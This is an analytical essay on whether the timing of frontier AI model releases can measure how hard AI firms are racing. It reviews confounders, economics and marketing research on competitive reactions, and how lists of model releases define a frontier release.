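# Measuring Race Intensity Among AI Firms from the Timing of Their Model Releases

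## What release dates can show about a race between AI firms

The companies that build the most capable AI models release new ones many times a year, sometimes on the same day or in the same week as each other. The intervals between launches have also shortened since 2023. Newspapers readily take such timing as a sign that the firms are racing. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), whose Hindi title means roughly "The AI race has quickened", supports this by counting 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. Such a count may be evidence of a race, but the firms might also have launched on the same dates without any rivals, because they had more chips, had cheaper methods or planned around the same conferences.

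A frontier laboratory is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models (models that can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks) at or near the best capability available. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a study of results on standard tests, lists eight for the years 2023 to 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba. Only the first five held the top position at some point. Laws usually define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training instead, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Capability seems the better criterion for studying rivalry, since a mediocre model gives rivals little reason to hurry, however much computation went into it.

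### From training to general availability

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, and then pre-train a base model on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A firm that learns of a rival's launch three days in advance therefore can't usefully change this stage in response.

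Post-training, the training that turns a base model into a usable product, is more flexible in length. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so they have to judge when to stop. They can also repeat post-training on the same base model, so one long training run can yield several products. The same experts found that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. That shift could let a firm release models more often, whether or not it faced pressure from rivals.

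Safety testing follows post-training or overlaps with it. Testers check whether the model can do dangerous things and whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the capability assessments as resource-intensive. The length of this stage varies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. In June 2026, the company wrote that it had spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and hardening the system. The two descriptions may not cover the same work, so they do not establish that OpenAI cut its testing. But a firm can shorten this stage at short notice by running fewer tests or accepting weaker results, which is a large part of why people worry about launch timing.

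The firm may then use a finished model internally before announcing it. Some models are only ever used internally, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. For the others, the firm announces the model, may give limited access to invited partners or people on a waiting list, and then makes it generally available, meaning that ordinary customers can use it without an invitation or a wait. If the firm also publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that others can download and run, there is another date to record. The Chinese firm Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let customers use it on hosted servers the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes this case and recommends that release records list these milestones separately.

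The announcement is the easiest of these dates to move, because it requires only a blog post and a presentable model. A firm can delay announcing a finished model for as long as it likes, but it can't move the announcement to before the model works. Limiting access lets the firm announce somewhat earlier, before it has the chips or safeguards to serve everyone.

Firms have less control over when a model becomes generally available, as GPT-5.6 shows. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced that the company was opening the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and promised wider access "in the coming weeks". Earlier that month, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public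 roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Officials ran further tests, and OpenAI then set the public launch for 9 July, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, four days after GPT-5.6 was announced but nine days before it became generally available, so the choice of date changes which firm appears to have responded to the other.

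### What race intensity means

Race intensity is how strongly a firm's choices about speed respond to what its rivals do, or to what it expects them to do. Those choices include how much computing power to put into research, how long to test, and when to launch. For example, a firm that learned its closest rival would be six months late might test for longer, or shift chips from research to paying customers. The more it would change its plans, the more it was racing, and a firm that would change nothing is not racing, even if it works fast.

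Race intensity is different from the number of competitors, since two firms can race harder than ten that serve separate markets and ignore one another. The effect of adding rivals also varies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) draws on an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation, in which competition stimulates innovation under some conditions and weakens the incentive to innovate under others.

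Release timing is also distinct from the speed of research, which is the main subject of formal models of racing. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and reaching a capability milestone earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The milestone is AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and the model does not include product launches. Even the date of that milestone would be a blunt measure of effort. In the calibrated version, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the milestone only from 18 months to 22.1, because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. A launch date is an even less direct measure, since the firm can choose it after the research is done.

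Firms can also be under strong race pressure without visibly reacting to each other's releases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Under the paper's racing strategy, each firm develops at maximum speed whatever the other's position. Two firms following this strategy would show no response to each other's launches, though each might be developing at maximum speed only because it expects the other to do so. Release dates that show no reactions are therefore only weak evidence against a race.

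AI firms also compete in ordinary ways, over price, quality and attention. When Elon Musk announced that his company's Grok 4.5 would reach the public the next day, he compared it with Anthropic's Opus, calling it "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", in a post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*. Sellers of almost any product make such claims. This one shows that the company wants Anthropic's customers, but it would want them however fast it was developing models. The announcement also doesn't show when the company had set the release date internally, since it gave the public only one day's notice.

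### Why outsiders use launch dates, and what they infer

Ideally, one would measure a race using internal information, such as a team's deadlines, why they changed, and how many days testers requested and received. Firms mostly do not publish this information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how developers build, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models as limited, particularly for models that firms use only internally. Outsiders can sometimes learn more, but only with the firms' consent. METR, an evaluation organisation, obtained access to internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

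Firms publish launch dates on their own websites. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) took the dates of 47 models from those sites where it could. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the day on which a laboratory first publicly announced a model. These dates suit studies of markets or capability trends, but their drawback for studying a race is that a firm may have new capabilities well before it announces them. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag until deployment, and a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This drawback may grow. Of 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected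 public deployment.

With dates as the raw material, people who argue that firms are racing rely on four indicators.

Clustering means that more launches fall close together in time than independent scheduling would produce. Such an excess suggests that firms are watching each other and adjusting their launches. Measuring it requires an estimate of how many launches would fall close together if firms scheduled independently, since some still would.

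A counter-launch is a launch whose date a firm chose or moved because of a rival's launch, known or expected. The inference from timing to rivalry is more direct here because the firm gave up the date it would otherwise have preferred, which indicates how much the rival mattered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a worrying form of this response, in which a competitor's breakthrough presses other firms to release quickly, often by cutting planned safety evaluations short. The claim that firms release sooner because of rivals and the claim that they cut testing to do so need separate evidence. For example, a firm with a finished, fully tested model can move its launch from Thursday to Tuesday to share a rival's headlines without speeding up its research or testing.

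The pooled interval is the time between consecutive releases by any firm on a list, and the within-firm interval is the time between consecutive releases by one firm. The argument for measuring them is that firms that feel pressed will release sooner, so the intervals will shrink. But the pooled interval can also shrink when a firm is added to the list. If four firms each release a model every 120 days, on evenly spaced dates, the pooled interval is 30 days. A fifth firm on the same schedule can reduce it to 24 days even though no firm has sped up. Within-firm intervals avoid this problem, but they also shrink when a firm splits one product into several or repeats its post-training more often. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* partly corrects for this by counting only the dates on which a firm's best score on a given test went up.

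The leader–follower gap is how many months after the leader another firm or group reaches the same measured capability. A short gap supposedly puts pressure on both sides, because the leader cannot safely wait and the follower has a real chance of overtaking. Theory gives this some support. In the more restrained of the two strategies that Fudenberg and Koh study, the follower always develops at full speed, while the leader develops a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A wide gap therefore gives the leader more time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on a simulated race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The title states the main result, though a laboratory game is quite different from a company. The gap describes the firms' positions, so it can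 show that they have reason to race but not whether they do.

### One same-day launch, four explanations

Suppose firm A publishes a new model at ten o'clock on a Tuesday morning and firm B publishes one at noon. The public record consists of two blog posts with the same date. A researcher would want to know when B would have launched if A had planned all along to launch a month later.

The first explanation is that B reacted to A. B had planned to release its model the following week, but learned of A's launch from a leak or from the announcement itself and released it early. This explanation requires B's model to have been nearly finished already, since two hours or two days is enough time to publish a post and open access but far too little to train a model.

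In anticipation, B chooses its date weeks before A launches. B expected A to launch around that Tuesday because of rumours, A's habits or hints from A's staff, and set its own date to coincide. As with reaction, B's date would have been different without A, and B's launch is a counter-launch in both cases. But an anticipating firm may well try to launch first, in which case the earlier launch is the response. The order of two launches is therefore a poor guide to which firm was responding to the other.

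The two releases may instead have a shared cause. Both firms may have wanted to launch before the same conference or holiday, received new chips in the same quarter, or come out of a government review in the same week. B would then have launched on that Tuesday even if A had not launched. Such a cause is a confounder, meaning something other than rivalry that produces the same timing pattern. A shared cause and a reaction can also both affect the timing, as when a conference leads both firms to launch in the same week and B then picks the day because of A.

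Different firms' launches can also fall on the same day by chance. Suppose four firms each launch ten times a year, on dates drawn independently from about 250 working days. There are six pairs of firms, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of launches, which makes 600 in all. Each combination has a 1 in 250 probability of falling on the same day, so chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 same-day pairs of launches a year. About 12 pairs a year would fall in the same working week. If each firm launched five times a year, the same-day average would be 0.6. The expected number of coincidences quadruples when every firm doubles its launches, so a rise in same-day launches from one year to the next may only reflect a rise in the total number of launches.

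## Older research on product announcements and competitors' reactions

Two of the four explanations for a same-day launch, reaction and anticipation, assume that a firm will change its dates because of a rival. Since the 1980s, economists and marketing researchers have studied whether firms do this in markets such as software, air travel, groceries and films. None of these is much like the market for AI models, but the studies give some idea of how often firms respond to each other and whether a firm that responds moves towards its rival's date or away from it.

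### Why firms announce products early

A preannouncement is a public statement about a product before customers can use it, such as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 thirteen days before its public launch. Companies usually make one to persuade customers to wait. Suppose a customer needs a program for the next twelve months and will commit to only one. The program on sale today is worth 6 units a month to the customer, so buying now yields 72. A rival's program, at the same price, would be worth 10 a month but is not out yet. Waiting yields 9 × 10 = 90 if the rival's program arrives after three months, but only 60 if it arrives after six. The break-even point is 4.8 months, so the rival wins this customer only if the customer believes the program will arrive sooner than that. The rival therefore has a reason to promise an early date whether or not it can meet it.

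Waiting matters more when a product becomes more valuable as other people use compatible ones, a case that Farrell and Saloner (1986) analysed mathematically in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. Each sale of the old product adds to its installed base, the stock of existing users, which makes it more attractive to the next customer. The first people to adopt a new standard also bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility. As a result, customers may stay with the old product even when the new one is better, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". The market may also switch too readily ("excess momentum"), because customers who switch leave the remaining users of the old product stranded. A preannouncement can lead the market to adopt the new product by stopping the old product's installed base from growing before the new one arrives. In the model, this may or may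 not benefit customers overall. It is unclear how far the argument applies to AI, since a chatbot user gains little from other people using the same chatbot. It probably applies better to companies that have built their own software around one firm's models.

Preannouncing also has drawbacks. The firm's own customers may put off buying its current product, rivals get more notice, and the firm loses credibility if it misses the date. Eliashberg and Robertson (1988), in *New Product Preannouncing Behavior*, surveyed marketing managers to find out which firms preannounce anyway, and 51 percent of respondents reported doing so. Firms were more likely to preannounce if they were small, if they did not dominate their market, and if customers found it expensive to switch suppliers. The first two results make sense, because a firm with few sales loses little when customers delay their purchases.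 If AI firms behave the same way, challengers will tend to announce longer before their products are finished than leaders do, so a list of announcement dates would make challengers look faster than they are.

Vaporware is the software industry's name for a product that a firm announces and then delivers late or never. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) combined a model of how a firm might deter competitors with data on software announcements from the 1980s and 1990s. They concluded that some firms tried to discourage others from developing competing products by announcing release dates they did not expect to meet. Honest firms also miss their dates, so the researchers had to infer intent from which firms were late and in what circumstances.

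*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines a similar motive in a model where demand for a new product is uncertain. An established firm and a potential entrant each have a private estimate of that demand. The established firm may falsely announce a product to keep the entrant out. But the announcement could also encourage the entrant by suggesting that a well-informed firm expects demand. The established firm might then deter the entrant better by staying silent, in which case an aggressive firm would make no early announcement to count.

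Customers would ignore announcements if they expected all of them to be false. In *Vaporware*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010) treat announcements as "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make, and ask why anyone should believe them. In their model, the firm cares about its reputation, and its announcements convey some but not all of the information about the product's quality.

The main lesson for launch timing is that an announcement can itself be the competitive move. A firm with nothing ready when a rival launches can still publish a blog post that afternoon about a model it expects to finish in two months. The public record would then contain two announcements from the same day. The second would be a response to the first, but it would not be evidence that the second firm had trained or tested anything faster.

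### How often and how fast competitors respond

*Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses* (Chen, Smith and Grimm, 1992) examined how the features of competitive moves among US airlines related to the number and speed of competitors' responses. Moves drew more responses when they affected more competitors or were in markets that mattered more to those competitors. Strategic moves, and moves that took substantial effort to carry out, drew fewer and slower responses than tactical ones.

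A new AI model could fall on either side of that last distinction. A rival can respond within days by cutting prices or changing a launch date, but may need many months to respond with a better model. Someone who looks only at the week after a launch will find the first kind of response and miss the second, which is arguably more important for safety.

Contrary to their prediction, Chen and colleagues also found that competitors with a high stake in the market under attack reacted slowly. Perhaps these firms thought longer because a mistake would hurt them more. Whatever the reason, a slow response is not good evidence that a firm is indifferent to its rival.

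In *New Product Announcement Signals and Incumbent Reactions*, Robertson, Eliashberg and Rymon (1995) ran a field study among managers in the United States and the United Kingdom on how established firms react to announcements made before a product reaches the market. They identified factors that make a response more or less likely. Such a response can reach customers before the announced product does, which is another reason not to infer much from the order of two launches.

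Hultink and Langerak (2002), in *Launch decisions and competitive reactions*, separated the strength of a reaction from its speed. Firms reacted more strongly when they perceived a launch as hostile or the rival as committed to it, and faster when they perceived the launch as having serious consequences for themselves. A quick response may therefore be weak, which is a problem for using the gap between two launches to measure intensity, since the gap measures only speed.

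Firms may benefit from reacting quickly to competitors. Fein, Robertson and Gatignon (1997), in *Incumbent defense strategies against new product entry*, found that established firms across a wide range of industries judged their defence against a new product more successful when they had reacted faster, and less successful when they had used more instruments at once, such as changing price, advertising and distribution together. These are perceptions of success, and managers who acted quickly may be inclined to view that choice favourably. Such surveys also depend on managers noticing and remembering a rival's move, so they are a poor way to estimate what share of moves went unanswered.

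Sales records are better for that purpose. Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion*, used four years of weekly data on the three leading brands in each of more than 400 categories of consumer goods in the Netherlands. They forecast each brand's prices and advertising from past data, then made a second forecast that included an unexpected price promotion or burst of advertising by a rival. The difference between the two forecasts was their estimate of the brand's reaction. The same comparison would be harder to make for AI launches, because four years of weekly data provide about 200 observations for each brand, while even a firm that launches a model every month provides only 48 launches in that time.

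Rival brands most often did not react. In the short run, 53.7 percent of price promotions met no price response from the rival brand, and 85.1 percent met no advertising response. 82.5 percent of advertising attacks met no advertising response. Some of these brands hardly ever advertised, which inflates the two figures for advertising responses, but even among regular advertisers, more than half of the attacks drew no advertising response.

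Brands that changed their own prices in response to a price promotion did not always retaliate. Retaliation followed 30.4 percent of promotions, and another 15.9 percent led to what the researchers call accommodation, in which the rival reduced its own promotional effort. In the Dutch market for toilet tissue, for example, the leading brand responded to a challenger's price promotion by raising its own prices somewhat and, after two months, advertising considerably more. Counting only price cuts made in the same week would have missed both responses.

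Not reacting was often sensible, because most attacks did the rival brand no harm. About 60 percent of promotions had no significant effect on the rival's sales, and the rest were split almost evenly between those that hurt the rival and those that helped it. The published version, *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (2005), also concludes that not reacting is the most common response and often a sound one. Firms that did retaliate often chose an ineffective instrument.

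It is hard to say whether AI firms should respond more or less often than grocery brands. Steenkamp and colleagues found more aggressive price retaliation in growing categories and against more powerful attackers, and less in concentrated markets, where a few brands have most of the sales. The market for frontier models is both growing and concentrated, so these findings give conflicting predictions. A price promotion is also a much smaller event than a new model. Still, a price cut is about the easiest thing for a competitor to see and copy, and competitors did not respond to more than half of them with price cuts of their own. A short gap between two launches is therefore not enough to show that the second was a response to the first.

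### Release dates in the film industry

Choosing a film's release date looks more like timing a model launch. A film earns much of its money soon after it opens, audiences have limited time, and distributors compete more through release dates than ticket prices.

Krider and Weinberg (1998), in *Competitive Dynamics and the Introduction of New Products*, modelled two films that compete for a busy season such as the summer. A film that opens at the start of the season gets the most weeks of high demand, but it may have to share the audience with the other film. One that opens later loses some of those weeks but avoids competing directly. Depending on how attractive the films are and how quickly interest in them fades, either both open at the start or one of them waits. The weaker film usually has more reason to wait. They compared the model with the summer season of 1990 in North America and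 found the pattern of openings broadly consistent with it.

Einav (2010), in *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, estimated a model of the release-date game from film distributors' actual choices. In the model, distributors choose release dates one after another without knowing everything about each other's films. He found that they released too many films around big holiday weekends, and that moving some of these by one or two weeks would raise total box-office revenue. Distributors try to avoid strong rivals, but the holiday audience is attractive enough that they still release films too close together.

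So films can open close together even though every distributor would rather have the weekend to itself. The holiday attracts them all, and rivalry reduces the clustering that results. To measure how strongly distributors respond to each other, a researcher would have to know how many films would have opened that weekend if distributors had ignored one another, which may well be more than the number that did.

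The comparison with AI has limits. Film distributors often publish release dates months ahead, which lets competitors plan around them, while AI firms may give a day's notice or none. Also, someone who sees one film this weekend can see another next weekend, but a company that has just moved its software to one firm's model may not want to move again for some time. Delaying a release therefore probably hurts an AI firm more than a film distributor.

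### Timing and recognition on Hugging Face

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) provides evidence from AI, though from a different group of developers. Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish AI models. Many of these are derivatives, which developers make by adapting a base model that someone else released. Liu and colleagues asked whether derivatives receive more recognition when they come out early and when few others come out at the same time.

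The framework comes from Hill and Stein's 2025 research on structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In Hill and Stein's account, the most promising projects attract the most scientists. Each scientist then has more reason to fear that another team will publish first, and so spends less time on the work. As a result, the most promising projects end up with lower-quality results. Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive suits this test because researchers can estimate a project's promise from what scientists knew beforehand, identify teams working on similar structures at the same time, and measure the quality of the result objectively.

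In the Hugging Face version, a popular base model is the promising project and its derivatives are the competing attempts. The researchers started from records of about 2.6 million models, which they retrieved on 3 February 2026. They selected the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and followed the derivatives that appeared within a year of each. After they removed repositories with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads as probable spam, they had 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models. A like is a mark of approval that a user of the site gives to a model. Their estimated relation, leaving out a constant and adjustments for the month in which the base model appeared, was:

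log(likes) = −0.0011 × days of delay − 0.0665 × log(crowding) + 0.2988 × log(own downloads) + 0.0597 × log(base model's downloads)

Delay is the number of days between the release of a base model and the release of its derivative. Crowding is the number of derivatives of the same base model released in the same week. Both coefficients are negative and statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each month's base models, the delay coefficient was negative in 11 of 12 months and the crowding coefficient in 10.

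If the logarithms are natural, a week's delay goes with about 0.8 percent fewer likes, and a month's delay with about 3 percent fewer. Doubling the number of derivatives released in the same week goes with about 4.5 percent fewer, roughly the same as six weeks of delay. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a developer would do better to wait a week if half as many derivatives were coming out the following week. Liu and colleagues emphasise the reward for being early, but their estimates also imply a reward for avoiding other people's releases.

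The numbers may not be reliable at face value because the likes are totals as of February 2026, so derivatives that came out later had less time to collect them. For a base model released in January 2024, an immediate derivative had about 25 months and one released a year later had about 13. Among derivatives of base models from the same month, each extra day of delay means almost exactly one day less on the site, so the regression cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Adjusting for downloads helps somewhat because they also accumulate over time. But downloads may depend on how early a model appeared, so adjusting for them could also remove part of the effect being studied.

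The researchers note that likes are a stand-in for quality and that technical benchmarks or safety evaluations would be better. This matters for the comparison with biology. In Hill and Stein's framework, a project that matures for longer should turn out better, whereas on Hugging Face the derivatives with more "maturation" received fewer likes. This is probably because likes measure attention, and people give more of it to whatever comes first. The delay before a derivative's release also doesn't measure how long anyone worked on it, since a developer could start six months after the base model appeared and finish in a weekend. The study therefore gives some evidence that the site rewards early release, but it does not test whether developers hurry as a result or whether hurrying makes their models worse.

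### When sharing a launch day pays

An AI firm might launch on the same day as a rival, even if waiting would bring it more attention, when it cares about how much attention it gets relative to that rival. Suppose a firm that launches alone gets 10 units of attention, two firms that launch on the same day get 5 each, and the rival has already fixed its date. If our firm waits a week, it gets 8 units, because some interest has passed by then, and the rival gets the full 10. Launching on the same day gives our firm 3 fewer units than waiting, but it gives the rival 5 fewer.

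A firm that cares only about its own attention should wait, since 8 is more than 5. But a firm may also mind how much attention its rival gets, perhaps because investors, customers and job applicants compare the two. Suppose it subtracts w times the rival's attention from its own. Launching on the shared day is then worth 5 − 5w, and waiting is worth 8 − 10w. The shared day is better when

5 − 5w > 8 − 10w, which means w > 0.6.

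At w = 0.3, for instance, launching on the shared day is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 5, so the firm waits. At w = 0.9, the values are 0.5 and −1, so the firm launches on the shared day. It gets less attention than it would by waiting, but it also takes 5 units away from its rival.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the firm loses by waiting. If a week's delay left it with 6 units, it would choose the shared day whenever w was above 0.2, and if the delay left it with 9, only when w was above 0.8. A fast-moving market, in which a model soon looks dated, would therefore produce more shared launch days even if firms' attitudes to their rivals stayed the same. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the rival keeps its date and that the two firms divide a fixed amount of attention. Two launches on one day might instead attract more press coverage than either would alone.

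Suppose the firms with w = 0.3 and w = 0.9 had each planned to launch two days before their rival, but changed their plans when they learned its date. Both have made a counter-launch in the sense used here, because each chose its date in response to the rival. But only the firm with w = 0.9 adds to a count of same-day launches. The firm with w = 0.3 reduces the number of launches that fall close together, and if enough firms behave like it, launches will be spread more evenly than chance would produce.

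An industry may contain some firms that avoid rivals' launch dates and others that deliberately match them, or one firm may behave differently towards different rivals. In the earlier example of four firms with ten launches each, chance alone produced an average of 2.4 same-day pairs a year. If avoidance removed one pair and deliberate matching added one, the average would still be 2.4. A count near the chance level is therefore compatible with strong rivalry. A count well above it would be better evidence that firms respond to each other, unless a shared cause explains it.

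## Lists of model releases and what counts as a frontier release

A researcher needs a list of model releases to count launches that fall close together or measure the days between launches. No official list exists. Researchers, journalists and hobbyists have made their own for different purposes, and their totals differ so widely that the choice of list can determine the result.

### The main lists

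Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, keeps the largest list of model releases. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out its rules. To qualify, a model must have a learning component, must actually have been trained, and must have reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning. These rules admit game-playing and weather-forecasting systems as well as chatbots, so a study of rivalry can use only a small part of the database. Such a study would get more from a separate table of models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number. For most of these models, Epoch AI gives two dates and says how customers can get access.

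Two shorter lists examine whether releases were speeding up. Segreto's newsletter essay *The Release Clock* (2026) counts 67 flagship releases by seven firms from the launch of GPT-4 to that of Kimi K3. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), found on a site that reposts Hacker News links, was written to check a remark by the writer Ethan Mollick that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster while other laboratories were not. It counts 13 releases for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek.

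Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives a figure of 223 releases by ten firms. Software wrote the Keenable report at a user's request, and Keenable warns that the extraction may contain errors. The data come from the *Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker* on mehmetbaykar.com, which is a better starting point for anyone who wants to use individual dates.

Economists have made the best-documented lists, because they need exact dates to test how markets react to a release. The 47 dates in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* extend an earlier list by Andrews and Farboodi of almost entirely closed models, whose weights the firm does not release. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, list 29 releases from five "frontier providers" and 36 from other firms, and link to a source for each.

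| List | Firms | Period | What it includes | Date it uses | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, whole database | Any | 1950 to 2026 | Any documented, trained model | Publication; the ECI table adds version release | 3,545 |
| Segreto | 7 | March 2023 to July 2026 | Flagship text and reasoning models; a family launched on one day counts once | Firm's announcement, checked against a public timeline | 67 |
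| SwiftAlerts | 5 | Early 2023 to June 2026 | Flagships and major new versions | Quarter of release | 44 |
| Release tracker, via Keenable | 10 | June 2018 to July 2026 | Public language models of any size | Tracker's release date | 223 |
| *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* | 8 | November 2022 to August 2025 | Major releases, open and closed | Firm's announcement | 47 |
| Borri and colleagues | 5, plus others | March 2024 to March 2026 | Major releases, in two groups by firm | Announced public release | 29 and 36 |
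| Amar Ujala | 4 | January to 18 November 2026 | Major models, with each family member separate | Launch | 44 |

### How much the rule matters

SwiftAlerts and Amar Ujala each list 44 releases, but SwiftAlerts covers five firms over three and a half years, while Amar Ujala covers four firms over less than eleven months. For the four firms that both cover, SwiftAlerts lists only 39 releases over its whole period.

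Some of the difference reflects a real increase in these firms' releases in 2026. But SwiftAlerts puts their combined rate at 15 releases for the year to June 2026, while Amar Ujala's count works out at about 50 a year. Most of that gap probably comes from what each source counts as a release. Amar Ujala counts the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 as three models and includes small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while SwiftAlerts tries to leave out minor updates.

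Three lists cover all of 2025, so that year allows a cleaner comparison. Borri and colleagues list 16 releases from their five frontier providers, Segreto lists 24 from seven firms, and the tracker lists 84 from ten. Segreto's two extra firms are xAI and Moonshot, which have three releases in Borri and colleagues' second group. Adding those three gives Borri and colleagues 19 releases from the same seven firms, against Segreto's 24. The difference of five must come from different judgements about which models were major.

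Those judgements can be wrong. Segreto and SwiftAlerts write that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with an ECI score of 154.6. SwiftAlerts includes DeepSeek V4, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro, released sixteen days after Muse Spark, scored lower, at 149.7. Because SwiftAlerts omits Muse Spark, its chart shows Meta's release rate falling to zero.

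The choice of list can also reverse a finding. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that long-term US bond yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The net change across all 47 releases was roughly zero. Andrews and Farboodi, whose list contained mostly closed models, had found only the fall.

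Finally, a rule that suits one purpose may make a list unsuitable for another. Borri and colleagues want to measure stock returns on separate days, so they count releases in their second group that share a trading day as one event, which reduces 39 releases to 36 events. One of the merged pairs was Amazon's Nova 2 and Mistral Large 3, both from 2 December 2025. Merging would hide these same-day launches from anyone studying how releases cluster.

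### Ways to define a frontier release

The simplest test of a frontier release is whether the firm presents the model as its flagship or gives it a new main version number. This test requires no measurement, but the firm controls the name. The names of OpenAI's models after GPT-5 are a poor guide to how much the models improved. The scores below are from Epoch AI and exclude the small versions and the more expensive "Pro" versions.

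| Model | Version release | ECI score | Change from OpenAI's previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | +2.90 (over o3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.84 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | +3.75 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | +2.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 | +0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.63 | +2.41 |

GPT-5.2, a point release (a smaller update between generations), brought a bigger gain than GPT-5. A list of only whole-number versions would contain one release from this period and miss a total improvement of 8.6 points, while including every new version number would add GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below its predecessor. SwiftAlerts' stated rule excludes point releases, to avoid rewarding firms for inflating their version numbers, but it names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among the models it includes.

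Borri and colleagues classify releases by firm rather than by model, which can lead to a related error. They put Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in their frontier group because Google made it. They put Grok 4 in the other group because xAI made it, though it has the same ECI score as OpenAI's o3.

A stricter approach counts only models that set a new record on an index. Keenable found that only 27 of the 223 releases in the tracker took the outright lead on the index it used. This rule filters out much of the marketing, but tiny differences in scores can decide which models count. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, above GPT-5.5 (158.6) but slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3), so it was not a record on any list that included the Pro version. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a confidence interval of 158.2 to 169.2, which is far wider than its gap from either model.

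The record rule has a worse problem for studying racing, because a model's status depends on what came out just before it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both appeared on 5 February 2026, with scores of 155.6 and 155.9. If GPT-5.3-Codex came out an hour earlier, Opus 4.6 never set a record and is left off the list. The rule therefore tends to remove the slightly weaker model from close contests, where rivalry would be most visible.

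Requiring a minimum gain over the firm's own earlier models avoids this, since rivals' launches no longer affect the result. The threshold is arbitrary, though. Of the five OpenAI models after GPT-5 in the table, four improved on the firm's previous best, three of them by at least 2 points and only GPT-5.2 by at least 3. A firm that splits its progress into smaller steps can also drop out of the count. With a 3-point threshold, none of the three releases after GPT-5.2 counts, even though together they added 4.9 points. Measuring each gain from the last release that counted fixes this, and GPT-5.5 then qualifies.

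The last common definition is based on training compute, which laws usually rely on. Epoch AI classes a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. It previously used the top five, so two studies that cite its frontier models may be using different sets. Its separate "large-scale" category covers models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That fixed threshold no longer excludes much, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 660 times higher.

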